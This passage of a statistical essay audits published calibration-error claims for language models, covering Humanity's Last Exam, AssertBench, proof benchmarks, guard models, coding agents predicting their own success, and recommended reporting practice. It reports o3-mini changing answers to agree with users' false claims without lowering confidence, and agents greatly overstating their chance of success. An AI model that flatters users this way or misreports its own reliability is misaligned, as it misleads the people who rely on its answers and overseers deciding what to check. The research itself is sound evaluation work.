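The 3.3-point difference between them is harder to judge. If both models are about 80% accurate and overconfident throughout, the difference would have to be at least 3.5 points to be significant with independent estimates, or 2.5 points with a correlation of 0.5. The ECEs alone are therefore not enough to tell which model is better calibrated, but a paired analysis of the individual answers might be.

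For the small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found ten-bin ECEs of 0.033 for stated confidence and 0.034 for the probe. At the models' accuracy of 28%, the null ECE is about 0.039 if the answers fill all ten bins equally, and lower if they don't. These results are therefore no evidence that either measure is miscalibrated or that one is better calibrated than the other. With 15 bins, the probe's ECE rises to 0.050, but the null ECE also rises, to about 0.048. Sampling agreement had a ten-bin ECE of 0.068, about three standard deviations above the null value, so it is probably miscalibrated.

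### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, by Phan and colleagues, has 2,500 questions, so sampling noise matters little when the calibration error is large. Its leaderboard reports RMS calibration error, using the default settings of code by Hendrycks and colleagues, but does not give the bin size. If each bin holds 100 answers, as in *AugMix*, an earlier paper led by Hendrycks, a calibrated model with 20% accuracy would score about 4% from sampling noise alone.

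The leaderboard had 55 entries after its September 2026 update and listed a calibration error for 53 of them. These errors ranged from 20% to 89%. Sampling noise adds little to errors this large and would account for no more than about 0.6 percentage points of even the lowest.

Some differences between models are also far too large to be due to chance. The models in second and third place had almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. The leaderboard reports intervals of about ±2 points for their accuracies, and rough intervals for their calibration errors would be similar.

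Most of the smaller differences are less certain. When the 53 models are sorted by calibration error, 46 of the 52 neighbouring pairs differ by two points or less. For the more accurate models, a difference of that size is within sampling noise unless the two models' estimates are strongly correlated. The leaderboard accounts for sampling noise in its accuracy ranking, where a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose 95% intervals lie entirely above its own, but it gives no intervals for calibration error.

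*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines why these two models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors. It compares each model with a random baseline, which keeps the model's answers but replaces each confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. The table adds the difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference | RMS calibration error | RMS error with random confidence |
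|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34.7 | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 58.9 | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 82.6 | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 85.0 | 83% | 45% |

The drop in calibration error from 83% for o1 to 34% for o3 is about 50 times the standard error of either figure. But o3 was not significantly better than its own random baseline, and the other three models were significantly worse than theirs. Han and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence in ten bins and saw no strong relationship. They note that on an exam where most models score low, a model can reduce its calibration error just by stating lower confidence on average. The improvement is therefore real, but it is not evidence that o3's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

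RMS calibration error cannot be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, whatever bins are used, but all four published errors in this table are. Rounding could explain this for o3 but not for the other three. Either the calculation leaves out some answers, or the averages and the calibration errors cover different sets of answers. Omitting roughly 5% of the answers would be enough to produce discrepancies this large.

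The random baselines are too low as well. Confidences drawn evenly from 0 to 100 should give an RMS error of about 41% at o3's accuracy and 51% at o1's, but the reported values are 36% and 45%. Discrepancies of two to six points are larger than the sampling error of these figures, which is below one point. They don't cast doubt on the difference between o1 and o3, but they make it unsafe to compare these scores with RMS errors computed with other code.

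The treatment of missing confidences can matter even more. Phan and colleagues' grading prompt has the judge record 100% when a response contains no confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 20% accuracy and omits its confidence on 5% of the questions. With bins of 100, those missing values alone would raise its RMS calibration error from about 4% to about 17%.

The benchmark's questions can also change. The Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, a version that it updates with corrections and feedback. The September 2026 release replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which could raise a model's calibration error even if the model stayed the same. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable, even when each version has many questions.

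In a second experiment, Han and colleagues found that prompt wording had a large effect on the calibration error of OpenAI's o3. They used the training questions of GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems. The model was right 96.7% of the time but had a mean confidence of only 84%, and its calibration error was 24%. When they asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer, o3's error fell to 9%, although it still did not give the explanations. The errors of the three other models, all between 3% and 4%, did not change. With about 7,500 questions, sampling noise is negligible, but the gap between o3 and the other models depends heavily on the prompt.

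A gap in calibration error is also weak evidence of how often a model makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases in which a model always reports 0% confidence. Its calibration error is 0 if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all correct.

### AssertBench

*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) tested whether language models change their judgement of a fact when a user claims that it is true or false. It presented 2,000 true statements from FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, to seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The user claimed to know that the statement was correct, to know that it was incorrect, or not to know. Each model gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100.

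All seven models had their lowest RMS calibration error when the user correctly called a statement true, and their highest when the user wrongly called one false. The difference was about 15 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 68 points for o3-mini.

With bins of 50 answers, a calibrated model with 80% accuracy would have a measured calibration error of about 5.7%. This bias would shrink the reported differences. The standard error of each calibration error is about one point, so the 15-point and 68-point differences are both well outside the noise, as is the difference between the two models' sensitivity to the user's claim.

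It is less clear what the differences mean. Because all the statements are true, a model that agrees with the user will be right when the user calls a statement true and wrong when the user calls it false. Lee and Chowdhary report that o3-mini's accuracy rose by over 35% when the user's claim was correct and fell by nearly 30% when it was incorrect. If these are percentage points, the two conditions differ in accuracy by about 65 points, which could produce nearly all of the 68-point change in calibration error even if confidence stayed the same. The result is strong evidence that o3-mini changes its answers to agree with users without lowering its confidence to match, but it is not separate evidence that the user's claim disrupts the model's confidence.

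Lee and Chowdhary report p-values for how often the models kept to their verdicts and for differences in mean confidence, but not for calibration errors. They print the code for their calibration measure, which counts every bin, including the most confident one, and puts any leftover answers in the last bin.

The code sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into bins of 50, even if this separates answers with the same confidence. If 600 answers have a stated confidence of 95%, they fill about 12 bins. A calibrated model would have an RMS error of about 3% on those answers from chance alone. Putting all 600 in one bin would reduce this to 0.9%. The extra error hardly matters for a difference of 15 points, but it could matter when comparing two well-calibrated models.

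### TCSAlgBench

*TCSAlgBench* is a much smaller test, with 398 theorems to prove. Each model states its confidence while writing a proof, and a panel of three GPT-5.5 judges then accepts or rejects the proof by majority vote. The bin size is set to 40 proofs, which gives nine bins if leftover proofs join the last bin, as in the AssertBench code.

The table compares the reported RMS errors with the null value for a calibrated model that has the same acceptance rate and nearly constant confidence. If its confidence varied more, the null value would be somewhat lower. The last column subtracts the squared null value from the squared error, sets negative differences to zero, and takes the square root.

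| Configuration | Accepted proofs | Reported RMS error | Null RMS error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol max | 18.1% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol xhigh | 15.6% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol high | 12.1% | 11.7% | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.5 xhigh | 10.8% | 19.1% | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.5 high | 10.1% | 17.3% | 4.5% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 xhigh | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0 |
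| Claude Opus 4.8 high | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 max | 1.8% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.5 is clearly miscalibrated at both high and xhigh effort. It also appears worse calibrated than GPT-5.6 Sol at high and max effort, by roughly 2.5 to 3.4 standard errors depending on the pair. For each model, the two effort levels differ by less than one standard error, so the data don't show which is better calibrated.

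GPT-5.6 Sol xhigh has an error below the null value, while the settings on either side of it, high and max, have errors above 10%. By the same kind of calculation, its error is about two standard errors below that of Sol max and three below that of Sol high. The evidence for a real difference is weaker than those gaps would normally suggest, because the calibration results come from one run per configuration and the 398 theorems come from only 138 papers. If a model tends to succeed or fail on several theorems from the same paper, the true standard errors are larger.

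The three Claude Opus 4.8 configurations have the lowest errors, but these are close to what a calibrated model would score by chance. Each configuration had only seven to nine accepted proofs. A model that gave every proof a confidence of 2% would do just as well. *TCSAlgBench* warns that the low errors don't show that Opus can identify its rare accepted proofs, and the paper recommends reliability diagrams, Brier scores and expert labels for a stronger conclusion.

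The labels add some uncertainty. One author checked ten accepted proofs by GPT-5.5 xhigh and found them all correct, but that result is compatible with up to about 26% of accepted proofs being wrong. In that case, the model's true success rate would be about 8% rather than 10.8%. This shift of under three points would not explain its calibration error of 19.1%, though it is larger than the difference between the two GPT-5.5 configurations. The check included no rejected proofs, so it cannot be used to estimate how many correct proofs the judges rejected.

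### The comparisons side by side

Each null value in the table uses the same measure as the reported error. The null values for Humanity's Last Exam assume bins of 100, and those for the MMLU comparisons assume 80% accuracy.

| Comparison | Answers | Bins | Reported errors | Null value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models on business ethics (Sun and colleagues) | 100 | 20 | ECE 37%, 14%, 9%, 7% | 7–14% | Only the first is clearly miscalibrated |
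| Laya (*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*) | At least 1,767 | 10, 15 or 20 | ECE 21% | At most 4% | Clearly underconfident |
| GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick (Dai and Wang) | 1,000 | 10 | ECE 8.2%, 11.5% | At most 3.2% | Both miscalibrated, order uncertain |
| Qwen2.5, stated confidence and probe (Ghosh and colleagues) | 842 | 10 | ECE 3.3%, 3.4% | At most 3.9% | No evidence of a difference |
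| o1 and o3 on Humanity's Last Exam (Han and colleagues) | About 2,500 | 100 answers each | RMS 83%, 34% | 3–4% | Clear difference |
| o3 and random confidence (Han and colleagues) | About 2,500 | 100 answers each | RMS 34%, 36% | 4% | No significant difference |
| Neighbours on the leaderboard (Phan and colleagues) | 2,500 | 100 answers each | Usually 0–2 points apart | 2–5% | Order mostly uncertain |
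| o3-mini with true and false user claims (Lee and Chowdhary) | 2,000 | 50 answers each | RMS 68 points apart | At most 7% | Clear difference |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol high and max (*TCSAlgBench*) | 398 | 9 | RMS 17–19%, 11–12% | 5–6% | Difference probably real |
| GPT-5.6 Sol high and max (*TCSAlgBench*) | 398 | 9 | RMS 11.7%, 10.8% | 5–6% | Order unknown |
| Three Opus 4.8 settings (*TCSAlgBench*) | 398 | 9 | RMS 1.7–2.5% | 2.0–2.3% | Consistent with calibration, order unknown |

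The broad findings hold up against sampling noise much better than the rankings do. Severe overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam, Laya's underconfidence, and the effect of a user's false claim on o3-mini are all far outside the noise. Most of the uncertain cases involve models whose errors differ by three points or less, or tests with only a few hundred questions. A paper can therefore be right that its models are overconfident even if its ranking of them is largely due to chance.

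These comparisons were hand-picked, so the share that fails the check does not estimate how often published calibration claims fail. Several were included because they report small differences or use small samples, and all report enough detail for at least a rough calculation. An audit of the field would need to draw papers at random, decide in advance which claim to test in each, and apply the same null value and interval method to all. It would also need to count the papers that don't report enough to check, since leaving them out could make the field look better than it is.

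## Calibration claims used for safety decisions

A safety decision often depends on a confidence threshold. A software company might let a coding agent merge its own changes when its confidence is above 80%, and a clinic might send patients a model's answers without review when its confidence is at least 99%. The safety of both policies depends on how often the model is wrong above the threshold. ECE is a poor guide to that because it averages over all answers. If a model gives 99% confidence on 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 47 of them right, the five-point gap adds 0.0025 to its ECE.

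A confidence threshold can be unsafe even when the model is well calibrated. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) uses 0.8 as the confidence above which developers are most likely to deploy code without further review. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences above that threshold average 0.9, one in ten of those judgements is still wrong.

### How many error-free answers a threshold needs

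Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 99% confidence and all 50 are right. If its real error rate at that confidence is $e$, this result has a probability of $(1-e)^{50}$. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which the probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-e)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

A perfect record on 50 answers is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, six times the 1% implied by the model's 99% confidence. With $n$ error-free answers, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 answers with no errors, or 473 with one error. If the model gives 99% confidence on a tenth of its answers, the evaluator needs about 3,000 questions to collect 299 such answers.

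*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, draws reliability diagrams with a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin. This exact interval for a proportion works even when a bin contains no errors. For 50 right answers out of 50, the two-sided 95% interval for accuracy runs from 92.9% to 100%. Its lower limit is slightly below the one from the calculation above because a two-sided interval splits the 5% between its two ends.

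A test that requires 299 error-free answers also fails many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A test that allows up to 12 errors in 2,000 answers is about as strict on a model at the limit, but it would pass the model with the 0.5% error rate 79% of the time.

### Maximum calibration error

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

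$$\text{MCE} = \max_b \big|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\big|$$

Maximum calibration error (MCE) seems well suited to safety decisions because averaging cannot hide a large error in one part of the confidence range, but a bin with one answer can determine the result for a test of thousands. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by the number of answers in the bin, and MCE does not. A single answer with a confidence of 0.5 has a gap of 0.5 whether it is right or wrong, and a single wrong answer at 0.75 has a gap of 0.75.

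MCE is also biased upward when all the bins are the same size, because it measures only the bin with the largest gap, and chance alone produces gaps. With ten equal-mass bins, the largest chance gap averages about 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 for a typical gap. A perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would have an MCE of about 0.075 on 1,000 questions and 0.17 on 200. Its ECE would be about 0.032 and 0.071, respectively.

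*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that equal-width binning often produces very small bins, especially at low confidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-mass bins and sets their number with Sturges' rule, roughly $\log_2 n + 1$, which divides its 1,000 test items into 11 bins of about 91 each. Equal-mass bins make MCE more stable, but they don't help an evaluator who needs the error rate above 99% confidence. The threshold determines which answers belong in that bin, so the evaluator can enlarge it only by collecting more answers above 99% confidence.

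### A proof benchmark that judges thresholds

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, judge confidence thresholds from the calibration gaps in individual bins. In one task from their benchmark, ProofGrid, models fill in steps removed from a formal proof. The task has 200 proofs, and a program checks the answers. Each model also states a confidence from 1 to 5. Arkoudas and Batzoglou convert these five levels to 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 and use them as the bins.

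Only three of the 24 models had an ECE below 0.2: GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.13. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that relying on answers with a confidence above 4 would be unsafe for almost all the models. They treat GPT-5.2 as an exception because its gap at level 5 was only 0.008. But they describe both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as severely miscalibrated at other levels, with MCEs of 0.5 and 0.75.

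The discussion gives neither intervals nor the number of answers at each level, but the published figures limit those numbers. A bin with a gap of 0.75 and $n_b$ answers adds $0.75\,n_b/200$ to the ECE. Gemini's total ECE is 0.12, so its worst bin can hold at most 33 answers. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.2's can hold at most 50. Both bins could be much smaller. One wrong answer at level 4 would produce Gemini's exact MCE, and one answer at level 3, right or wrong, would produce GPT-5.2's. Each finding of severe miscalibration could therefore rest on a single answer.

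The favourable result for GPT-5.2 is also less certain than it looks. A gap of 0.008 means that it got 94.2% or 95.8% of its level-5 answers right. The smallest sample that gives either figure is 24 answers, with one error. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy of 61% limits the sample to about 120 answers, with seven errors. The 95% interval for its error rate would run from 0.1% to 21% with 24 answers and from 2% to 12% with 120.

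The gap between a model's success rate and the probability assigned to its confidence level can mislead at level 5, because the prompt described that level as perfect confidence but the analysis counts it as 95%. A model that was always right at level 5 would have a gap of 0.05, which is larger than GPT-5.2's. Claude Opus 4.5's gap at that level was 0.05, which is consistent with a success rate of either 90% or 100%. For a confidence threshold, the error rate above it is more useful than this gap.

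The verdict is much better supported for the worst models. Mistral's Magistral, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 usually overstated their chance of success by 70 to 90 points. If level 5 meant a 95% chance of success, the chance of getting three out of three answers wrong would be 1 in 8,000. Even a 25-point gap takes few answers to confirm, because a model with 95% accuracy would get seven or fewer out of ten right only about 1% of the time.

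### Guard models

A guard model reads a user's request or another model's reply and classifies it as safe or harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the ECE of nine such models with 15 equal-width bins. Its main comparison uses 11 datasets of 100 to 2,853 items and gives no uncertainty intervals. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies, at 11.4%.

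The six guards tested are miscalibrated, but the evidence for their ranking is much weaker. On the 1,725 requests in WildGuardMix, a perfectly calibrated guard with 80% accuracy would have an ECE of at most 3% on average, while the six guards scored between 8% and 29%. Llama Guard 3 came second for requests, with an average ECE of 16.1%. On individual datasets, the difference between it and WildGuard ranged from 20 points in Llama Guard 3's favour to 21 points in WildGuard's. The average difference was 1.7 points, with a standard error of 4.8 points if the seven datasets are treated as a sample, so a different choice of datasets could easily reverse the order.

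Two of the datasets contain only harmful requests, so a guard that confidently labels everything harmful would have an ECE of almost 0 on them. Liu and colleagues' results for contextual calibration show how misleading such a low ECE can be. The method divides a guard's probabilities by those it gives to a blank input. WildGuard assigns a 99.5% probability of "safe" to a single space, so the correction multiplies its odds of answering "harmful" by about 200.

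| Requests | Share that are safe | WildGuard's original ECE | After contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69% | 33.8% | 58.7% |
| ToxicChat | 87% | 19.8% | 39.0% |

An evaluator who used only the two harmful sets would conclude that the correction had made WildGuard almost perfectly calibrated. Results on the other two sets suggest that WildGuard now confidently flags most harmless requests. The changes on those two larger sets are far too big to be due to chance.

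A high ECE can also be hard to interpret. On requests that include jailbreak attacks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 34.9% and an F1 score of 92.8% for WildGuard. F1 combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of items it flags that are harmful. An F1 of 92.8% means at most 13.4% of the classifications were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. Either most of the ECE is underconfidence, or the two figures use different labels. The distinction matters because an overconfident guard lets harmful requests through with high confidence, while an underconfident one mainly sends too many cases for review.

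Liu and colleagues also conclude that guards are inconsistent across the models whose replies they classify. To test this, they divided a test set into ten subsets of only 33 to 69 replies. At 80% accuracy, the ECE of an average-sized subset has a standard error of about 5.4 points. If a guard were equally miscalibrated on all ten subsets, its highest and lowest ECEs would still differ by about 17 points on average, and by more than 24 points in 5% of cases. The observed difference was 27 to 39 points for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2, WildGuard and HarmBench-Mistral, and 12 to 20 points for the other five guards. Their conclusion is therefore probably right for the first four guards but unproven for the rest.

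WildGuard and HarmBench-Mistral were both trained on replies from many different models, yet they are among the four guards with the widest differences. These results therefore don't support the paper's suggestion that such training makes a guard more consistent. MD-Judge, which had the narrowest differences, shows the small-group bias: its ECE was 12.9% on the full set and higher on all ten subsets.

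Newer guard papers report lower calibration errors, and some directly measure errors above a confidence threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 8.75% for its LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. It also reports the share of all items that each guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. This share is a proportion, so it needs no bins and has a simple confidence interval. To judge the threshold, though, the evaluator should divide the number of confident errors by the number of items above 90% confidence, not by the number in the whole test. If 2% of all items are confident errors and half the items are above the threshold, the error rate there is 4%.

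*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that its training method cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on BeaverTails, a set of labelled replies. With one version of the method, two Llama Guard 3 models still had ECEs of 26% and 23%. With a sample of 2,000 replies, as Liu and colleagues drew from BeaverTails, the standard error would be about one percentage point, which is small enough to confirm both the improvement and that the two models remain badly miscalibrated.

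A guard can also be unusable at a strict threshold because its scores don't vary enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons before answering and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When the researchers allowed only 1% of harmless items to trigger an alarm, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches. A few dozen harmful items would be enough to show a loss that large. The 1% limit is harder to verify, because ten false alarms on 1,000 harmless items are consistent with a real rate from 0.5% to 1.8%. The same paper's simpler guard had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%, but neither figure gives its error rate at the 1% limit.

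### Agents that predict their own success

If AI agents could predict their own failures, developers could send only the doubtful work to human reviewers. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Three models wrote code for each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that the code was correct. In a standard review, the agent only judged the code, while in an adversarial review it was instructed to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

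The table gives the overconfidence from each review in percentage points. The standard errors are calculated from the published Brier scores with the formula for the variance of the average gap.

| Model | Actual success | Mean prediction, standard review | Overconfidence, standard review | Overconfidence, adversarial review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 39 ± 5 | 26 ± 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 55 ± 6 | 40 ± 6 |
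| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 34 ± 5 | 20 ± 5 |

All six gaps are at least four standard errors from zero. A hundred tasks are too few to estimate ECE precisely, but enough to show that these predictions were far too optimistic.

The benefit of the adversarial prompt is probably real too, although Kaddour and colleagues give no intervals for the differences in ECE. Both reviews assessed the same code, so the actual success rate cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the change in mean prediction, a drop of 13 to 15 points. Even if that change varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, its standard error would be only three points.

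The drop in confidence did not necessarily make the agents better at spotting failures. GPT's predictions fell by 11 points for code that worked and 12 points for code that didn't. Gemini's and Claude's predictions fell more for code that failed than for code that worked, but neither difference was significant. Kaddour and colleagues also report that recalibrating GPT's standard predictions reduced their ECE to 0.01. A perfectly calibrated predictor would average an ECE of about 0.04 on 100 tasks, even with a single bin, so 0.01 suggests that they fitted the recalibration on the same tasks they used to test it.

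The study also tested whether agents predict better before any code exists. For all three models, AUROC was higher for predictions made before the work than for a standard review afterwards. For GPT, it was 0.62 before (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after (0.46 to 0.70). Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three differences is significant on its own, but find the consistent direction suggestive. If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all differ in the same direction a quarter of the time.

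The three models failed on 216 of their 300 attempts. In the standard review, 72% of these failures received a predicted chance of success of at least 70%, compared with 45% in the adversarial review. The improvement is well outside sampling noise, but accepting code at that threshold would still let through nearly half of the failures, even with the adversarial review.

*Blind Spots* (2026) found the same overconfidence in agents that predicted their success at command-line tasks before starting. On one benchmark, predictions exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. With 100 tasks, the standard error would be about five points, so even the smallest gap would probably be real. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were two or three points larger. At a success rate near 50%, detecting a three-point increase with 80% power would take more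 than 4,000 tasks in each benchmark.

### A low ECE with an untested middle range

Chang (2026), in *TRW*, reports one of the lowest calibration errors in a safety-related study. A planning system for simulated flood rescues predicts whether a route will stay open until a rescue boat or evacuation team gets through. Chang recalibrated the predictions on 300,273 cases and tested them on 62,977 new ones. The ECE was 0.0045 (95% interval 0.0024 to 0.0070), far below the limit of 0.05 Chang had set in advance. The interval comes from resampling whole simulated floods, each with its own random seed.

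Most of these predictions were easy. In the recalibration data, 86.2% were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 1.17% were between 0.2 and 0.8. The middle range therefore has almost no influence on the average. The ECE on those data was 0.0048. If all of it came from the middle range, the average gap there would be

$$\frac{0.0048}{0.0117} \approx 0.41$$

A system can have an overall error of half a percentage point even when the routes it gives a 50% chance of staying open actually stay open 9% of the time.

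The middle range still contains about 3,500 predictions, which would be plenty if they were independent. But they come from only 20 random seeds, each reused under 19 settings, so they carry much less information than 3,500 independent predictions would. Chang states that the sparse middle bins rule out any claim about calibration in a particular part of the range. The system authorises actions with an uncertainty of up to 0.30. If uncertainty here means the probability of being wrong, that limit lies inside the sparse range.

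A low ECE in one setting may not carry over to others. Chang fitted an earlier recalibration to simulations in which the system checked conditions every 300 seconds, and it had an ECE of 0.00475. On simulations with other checking rules, its ECE rose to 0.055, above the limit, so Chang rejected it and fitted the final version on all 19 settings.

Calibration was also worse among the predictions that led to action. In a separate experiment, Chang divided irreversible actions that the system had authorised into 12 groups. Three groups had an estimated error above 0.05, and the upper limits for all 12 ranged from 0.06 to 0.13. These groups were much smaller than the main test, so some of the increase may be noise. Even so, the ECE of 0.0045 for all predictions cannot be used as an estimate of the error among those the system acts on.

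### Accepting an unreliable model and rejecting a sound one

Poor calibration statistics can lead an evaluator to accept an unreliable system or reject a reliable one. Chang's first recalibration is the clearest example of the first mistake, since it would have passed a test run only under the original conditions. WildGuard's near-zero ECE on harmful requests could mislead an evaluator in the same way. Both tests contained the wrong mix of examples, and adding more of the same kind would only have made the misleading result look more precise.

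The evidence that sound models are wrongly rejected is less direct. The Alzheimer's classifier could have failed because of a faulty bootstrap interval, and each of the two high maximum calibration errors in ProofGrid could be due to a single answer. But the data are too limited to show that any of these models is sound.

Underconfidence can also lead a user to reject good work. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* points out that underconfidence like Laya's sends answers to a reviewer unnecessarily but doesn't hide mistakes. If answers below 80% confidence go to review, a model that states 74% confidence but is right 95% of the time would have all of those answers reviewed. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of success three-quarters of the way through its work. Its estimates averaged 17%, but it succeeded 27% of the time. A rule that stopped attempts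 with low estimates could therefore have ended some that would have succeeded. However, the ten-point gap is only about two standard errors, and it is one of nine such comparisons.

Large overconfidence is much better established than either mistake. The coding agents overestimated their success by 20 to 55 points after finishing their work, and the worst ProofGrid models were wrong on nearly everything they were sure of. Even with missing intervals and small samples, these results support the conclusion that a user should not use the models' confidence to decide which work goes unchecked. The same statistics are too weak to justify approving a model. The most favourable threshold result among these studies, for GPT-5.2's level-5 answers on ProofGrid, still does not rule out an error rate of 12% or more.

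## What a calibration report should contain

Many doubts about published calibration results arise because reports omit a few numbers, such as how many level-5 answers GPT-5.2 gave on ProofGrid. The minimum report in this table uses only data evaluators have already collected.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Number of questions, and of answers in each bin | Trusting a gap based on three answers as much as one based on three hundred |
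| Source of the confidence, exact prompt, and treatment of missing values | Mistaking a change of method for a change in the model |
| Binning rule, including edges and ties, and code version | Comparing numbers that come from different formulas |
| Null ECE for the same confidences and bins | Reading chance gaps as miscalibration |
| Debiased estimate, showing any negative value | Overstating the error, especially for well-calibrated models |
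| Interval from a method with known coverage | Treating the estimate as exact, or rejecting a sound model because of a faulty bootstrap |
| Paired differences between models, with intervals | Ranking models whose order is due to chance |
| ECE with several numbers of bins | Relying on a number of bins that happens to hide errors |
| Accuracy and a proper scoring rule | Rewarding a model that gives every answer the same confidence |
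| Confidence and grade for each question | Leaving readers unable to check the other results |

The last item is the most valuable, because a reader can calculate most of the others from it. The file needs one row per answer, with a question identifier, the unrounded confidence, and the grade. If several questions share a passage, the file also needs a passage identifier, because readers can't calculate a valid interval without it.

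The reported code version should cover the grading code as well as the binning code. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's output, and the model's measured accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57%. If the model's confidences stayed the same, that change would move the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 33 percentage points.

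When confidence comes from agreement among sampled answers, the report should also give the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At temperatures near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so its measured confidence is close to 100% on nearly every question. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour.

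A confidence interval can miss the true value more often than its stated level implies, even for a simple measure such as accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small test results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also fell short, while the Wilson interval came close to its stated level.

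To compare two models, Miller proposes a table with the difference between their scores, its standard error, a 95% interval, and the correlation between their per-question scores. In a fictional example, one model trails another by 3.1 points on 164 coding questions, but the interval runs from −7.2 to +1.0. The same layout works for differences in average overconfidence or in the Brier score. An ECE difference needs an interval whose coverage the evaluator has checked by simulation.

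The evaluator should choose the numbers of bins in advance and give the null ECE for each. If a model states only a few confidence values, the report can use one row per value instead of bins.

### The worked example, reported badly and well

A bad report of the worked example could be a single sentence: "The model is well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.02." The arithmetic is correct if the evaluator put all 100 answers in one bin, but the sentence gives no sign of that or of how few answers there were. A better report would be:

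> The model answered 100 independent questions and stated a confidence between 50% and 100% for each answer. It was right on 73% of them (95% Wilson interval 64% to 81%) with a mean confidence of 75%, so it was overconfident by 2 percentage points on average (95% interval −6 to 10). ECE was 0.06 with five equal-width bins of 20 answers each, 0.02 with two bins split at 0.8, and 0.02 with one bin. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03 with the same bins. The debiased squared error was −0.004, and the 90% interval for RMS calibration error was 0 to 0.10 by Sun and colleagues' method. The Brier score was 0.18, compared with 0.20 for a constant confidence of 73%. These results do not show whether the model is well calibrated. The prompt, the code, and every confidence and grade are in the accompanying file.

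### Existing proposals

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge show why accuracy and ECE are not enough. They took a widely used image classifier and replaced its confidence on every image with its accuracy on 10,000 separate images. They then compared this with temperature scaling on 40,000 test images:

| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score (summed over all classes) |
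|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 9.4% | 0.227 |
| After temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.220 |
| The same for every image | 85.1% | 0.2% | 0.275 |

The constant confidence has by far the lowest ECE, and only the Brier score reveals the problem. Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend reporting a measure based on a proper scoring rule alongside calibration error, and choosing the two together. The debiased squared calibration error and the Brier score pair well because squared calibration error is one of the Brier score's two parts.

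The proposal concerns which measures to report. Sampling noise hardly matters with 40,000 images, but a report on 100 questions also needs the null value and interval.

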